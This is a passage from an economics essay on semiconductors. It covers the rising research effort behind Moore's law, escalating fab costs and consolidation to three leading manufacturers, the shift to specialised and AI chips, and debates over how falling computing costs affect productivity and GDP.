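The first step is Bloom and colleagues' own alternative estimate. The other steps are guesses, and the critics mean them to demonstrate that the result is fragile. They say it is implausible that the number of researchers needed for a doubling stayed constant. In a reply printed with the essay, the original team asks whether anyone believes that the effective number of researchers working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005.

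The third step has the largest effect and the least direct support. It relies on a study of mathematically gifted American teenagers, which found that those in the top 0.25 percent were about six times as likely to later earn a patent as those near the bottom of the top 1 percent. Guzey and colleagues have no data showing that the average ability of chip researchers fell. Bloom and colleagues' method also corrects for talent to some extent, since less able researchers usually earn less and so add less to its measure of research effort. How well this works is unknown, because pay varies much less than ability in many jobs.

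Costs have still risen even if all four adjustments are right. If chip firms need more people because the best engineers left for software companies, or because large firms are slow, they still have to pay those people. Only the first two adjustments remove spending unrelated to Moore's law, and they leave a fourfold rise. Even the second is doubtful. Bloom and colleagues tried a rough version of it by giving half weight to firms whose chip research was probably less relevant, and the estimate rose from 8 to 11, presumably because those firms did a larger share of the research in the 1970s.

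Duplicated work could lower the 18-fold figure too. If many teams chase the same idea, doubling the number of researchers produces less than twice as many ideas. Bloom and colleagues test a version in which output rises with the number of researchers to the power of 0.75, so an 18-fold increase in researchers counts as only about a ninefold one. The research effort needed to keep the growth rate steady has therefore risen at least several-fold, but the exact figure depends on choices that are hard to check.

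### Three companies left

Factories have also become more expensive. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) reports that the cost of a leading-edge factory rose 11 percent a year for 25 years, to about $7 billion in 2017. The combined cost of building a factory and developing its manufacturing process rose 13 percent a year from 2001 to 2014. Chip sales grew only about 5 percent a year between 1996 and 2016. If sales grew at that rate from 2001 to 2014, these fixed costs nearly tripled relative to sales.

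Manufacturers coped partly because many of their competitors gave up:

| Period | Companies with a leading-edge factory |
|---|---|
| 2002–2003 | 25 |
| 2014–2016 | 4 (Intel, TSMC, Samsung, GlobalFoundries) |
| After August 2018 | 3 (Intel, TSMC, Samsung) |
| 2026 | 3 (Intel, TSMC, Samsung) |

As the number of companies in the market fell from 25 to four, their average share rose from 4 percent to 25 percent, or by about 14 percent a year. Together with market growth of 5 percent, that more than covered costs rising by 13 percent. Intel could not benefit in this way because it already dominated its market, and its fixed costs rose from 60 percent of its variable costs to over 100 percent in about a decade.

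With only three companies left, consolidation can't offset rising costs for long. Going from three equal companies to one would triple the survivor's sales, but if costs keep growing 13 percent a year and the market 5 percent, that gain would be used up in about 15 years. Thompson and Spanuth projected that the leading edge would support only one manufacturer by sometime between 2026 and 2032. They meant this to show that the trends could not continue, and they expected manufacturers to release new nodes much more slowly.

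That has partly happened, since TSMC now introduces new nodes less often. But all three companies now make chips at nodes they call 2 nanometres or below, and the market has grown in a way the old trend did not predict. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent $60 billion on AI chips in one quarter of late 2025. At that rate, a year's spending on AI chips would equal about 70 percent of the whole chip industry's revenue in 2016. Much of this money goes to chip designers such as Nvidia, but the spending also creates orders for chip factories.

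### Why computing might split

For decades, better processors attracted more buyers, whose money paid for the next improvement. Economists call a product with broad uses and a long cycle of improvement like this a general-purpose technology. Thompson and Spanuth argue that the cycle has now reversed for ordinary processors (CPUs). Slower improvement gives people less reason to upgrade, which leaves less money for further improvement. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were replacing their PCs every five to six years, up from every four. American smartphone owners kept their phones for an average of 23 months in 2014 and 31 months in 2018.

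Slower improvement in CPUs also makes specialised chips a better investment. Designing and making one at the leading edge cost about $80 million in 2018, which the buyers of that design have to cover. In the 1990s, ordinary CPUs would soon have caught up with a specialised chip that was twice as fast. Thompson and Spanuth compare a specialised chip with a series of improving CPUs that costs the same in total, and calculate how many specialised chips a company would have to make for them to be the better choice. The table gives their thresholds, and adds how long a CPU would take to catch up if the specialised chip stayed the same.

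| Speed advantage | CPUs improve 48% a year | CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100× | 83,000 chips; 12 years to catch up | 15,000 chips; 60 years to catch up |
| 2× | 1,000,000 chips; 1.8 years to catch up | 81,000 chips; 9 years to catch up |

An $80 million design adds about $5,300 to the cost of each chip if 15,000 are made. That is worth paying for a lasting hundredfold advantage, which explains why large technology companies were among the first to design their own chips.

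The 8 percent is the rate for 2008 to 2013, and it seems to come from the official price index, which missed much of the progress in those years. If the quality-adjusted price of processors really fell by 10 to 20 percent a year, buyers got 11 to 25 percent more performance per dollar each year, and CPUs would take three to seven years to catch up with a chip twice as fast. The thresholds would then lie between the two columns. Specialised chips still became much easier to justify, but the change was smaller than in the table.

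Three groups would be stuck with slowly improving CPUs. The first has work, such as databases, that does not suit specialised hardware. The second, such as a research scientist with an unusual calculation, needs too few chips to justify the cost of designing a specialised one. The third would have enough demand if its members pooled it, but they can't coordinate.

### What has happened since 2021

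AI developers fit the prediction well. Even at an average price of $60,000 per chip, $60 billion a quarter buys a million chips, far above any threshold for switching away from slowly improving CPUs. The chips they buy have also improved much faster than CPUs.

Scientists who need high-precision FP64 arithmetic, for example, moved to specialised hardware but were still left behind. FP64 has been getting slower on Nvidia's top chips because the chips now suit a different and much larger group of customers.

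The evidence that CPU development is losing the funding it needs is weaker. Specialised chips and CPUs come out of the same factories, so AI companies help pay for manufacturing methods that CPU makers also use. Consumers still help pay for new nodes too, since Apple's latest phone processor is on a newer node than Nvidia's B200. Thompson and Spanuth also cite a forecast that factories would be making 5-nanometre chips at scale by 2026, but TSMC introduced that node in 2020. CPUs have improved slowly on programs that need one fast core, but Amdahl's law and the limit on voltage would have caused that even if CPU sales had stayed strong.

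Cloud computing has helped small users, as Thompson and Spanuth expected it might. A cloud company can buy or design specialised chips and rent them to thousands of customers, none of whom could justify designing a chip alone. Google, for example, has rented out its own AI chips since 2018. Renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in October 2026, so 100 hours cost $274, whereas buying the chip cost about $26,000 in 2025. But renting only gives people access to chips that already have a large market, which doesn't help someone whose database or unusual simulation needs a different design. Small users also have to compete with AI companies for the same supply.

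### Do slower chips mean slower growth?

Flamm draws on a large economic literature that links better chip manufacturing to cheaper chips, cheaper chips to more investment in information technology, and that investment to higher output per hour worked. If those links hold, slower progress in chips may be an important cause of weak productivity growth. He also expects the cost and energy use of cloud computing to rise in proportion to its scale unless software improves a lot. That is too pessimistic for AI so far, since the computing power of new AI chips has grown faster than their power consumption.

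The direct effect of cheaper hardware on a typical company is small. If computers make up 1 percent of its costs, a 36 percent annual fall in their price reduces its total costs by about 0.36 percent a year, and a 19 percent fall reduces them by about 0.19 percent. Any larger effect has to come from changes the company makes because computing is cheap, such as reorganising its work or offering new products, and the effect of those changes is much harder to measure.

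Byrne and colleagues found that chip prices kept falling fast, but they say that replacing the official index with theirs would leave real GDP growth almost unchanged. Although the two indexes differ by 36 percentage points a year for 2009 to 2013, the effect would be small because GDP counts only final products, and most chips are parts of something else.

Adjusting chip prices for quality changes a country's GDP only through the chips it exports or imports directly. For example, a $200 chip goes into a computer that sells for $1,000, so the chipmaker adds $200 to GDP and the computer maker adds $800. Statisticians then decide that the chip's quality-adjusted price has fallen by 10 percent since last year, so $200 now buys what would have cost $222. The chipmaker's real output rises to $222, but the computer maker has also used $222 worth of chips, so its contribution falls to $778 and the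 total is still $1,000.

This result is about statistics, so it does not conflict with Flamm's argument. An error in the chip index barely affects measured GDP, but a real slowdown in chips can still make computers improve more slowly, and computers are final products when businesses or households buy them. The two sides do disagree about whether such a slowdown occurred. Byrne and colleagues conclude that worries about chips fading as a source of growth were unwarranted for their study period, which ended in 2013. That conclusion depends on their price index, which probably overstates the fall in prices.

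Errors in the price indexes for finished equipment would matter more for GDP. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, cite an estimate that about half of American investment in electronic equipment, and 60 percent of consumer spending on it, is adjusted using price indexes with little research to show that they separate quality changes from inflation.

### Which price of computing matters to users?

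Coyle and Hampton tried to measure the cost of computation regardless of chip type. They matched SPEC scores to the inflation-adjusted prices of CPUs from 2000 to 2022 and estimated a separate rate of change for each of three periods. To measure the cost on GPUs, they used Epoch AI's data on 470 of them. The table converts their rates from base-10 logarithms, which look small, to ordinary annual changes.

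| Cost of computation | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs, integer, many jobs at once | −44% | −22% | −11% |
| CPUs, integer, one job at a time | −22% | −13% | −5% |
| CPUs, floating point, many jobs at once | −45% | −21% | −9% |
| CPUs, floating point, one job at a time | −30% | −17% | +15% |
| Average of the four CPU measures | −36% | −19% | −3% |
| GPUs (from 2006) | – | −28% | −17% |
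| Official price index for semiconductors | −6% | −5% | −3% |

The cost of computing depends on the work a user does. From 2015 to 2022, costs fell by about 10 percent a year for someone running many separate jobs but rose for someone running a single floating-point program. The chip shortages after 2020 may explain part of that rise. The figures rely on SPEC scores, which come mainly from servers, so they may not describe laptops or phones well.

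To estimate how fast the overall cost of computing fell, Coyle and Hampton had to guess what share of computing runs on GPUs, because nobody has good data on it. If GPUs made up 5 percent of computing by 2022, the cost fell about 4 percent a year after 2015; if they made up half, it fell about 17 percent a year.

Coyle and Hampton conclude that computing is unlikely to have caused the productivity slowdown, because the decline in computing costs slowed only in the mid-2010s, a decade after productivity growth did. Their own estimates do not support this timing. The annual fall in CPU costs roughly halved after 2005, from 36 to 19 percent, as it did in every version that includes GPUs. In the version where GPUs reach half of all computing, costs fell almost as fast after 2015 as in the ten years before, so the only clear slowdown is the one in 2005. That is close to both the end of Dennard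 scaling and the start of the productivity slowdown. The timing does not prove that computing was the cause, but it removes Coyle and Hampton's main reason for thinking it unlikely.

Their other argument is stronger. They say computing power does not limit productivity, because computing kept getting much cheaper and people used far more of it, yet only a minority of firms used digital technology to raise their productivity. The rest lacked the skills, software or organisation to do so. A 19 percent annual fall in cost is still very fast compared with almost anything else a company buys. Productivity growth in the British information and communication industry, which uses computing heavily, more than halved between 1998–2007 and 2008–2019 but remained the fastest of any sector.

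AI companies in 2026 are an exception because they are short of computing power. Most other firms are probably closer to the situation Coyle and Hampton describe, where cheaper chips alone would change little.

Even a perfect measure of the cost of computation would not show how much it is worth to users. Coyle and Hampton compare computing with telecommunications, where the price of sending a byte in Britain fell by about 90 percent in the decade from 2010. Phone customers did not become ten times better off, because a byte of video is worth much less to them than a byte of text. Similarly, a faster chip brings little benefit if slower software uses up the extra speed.
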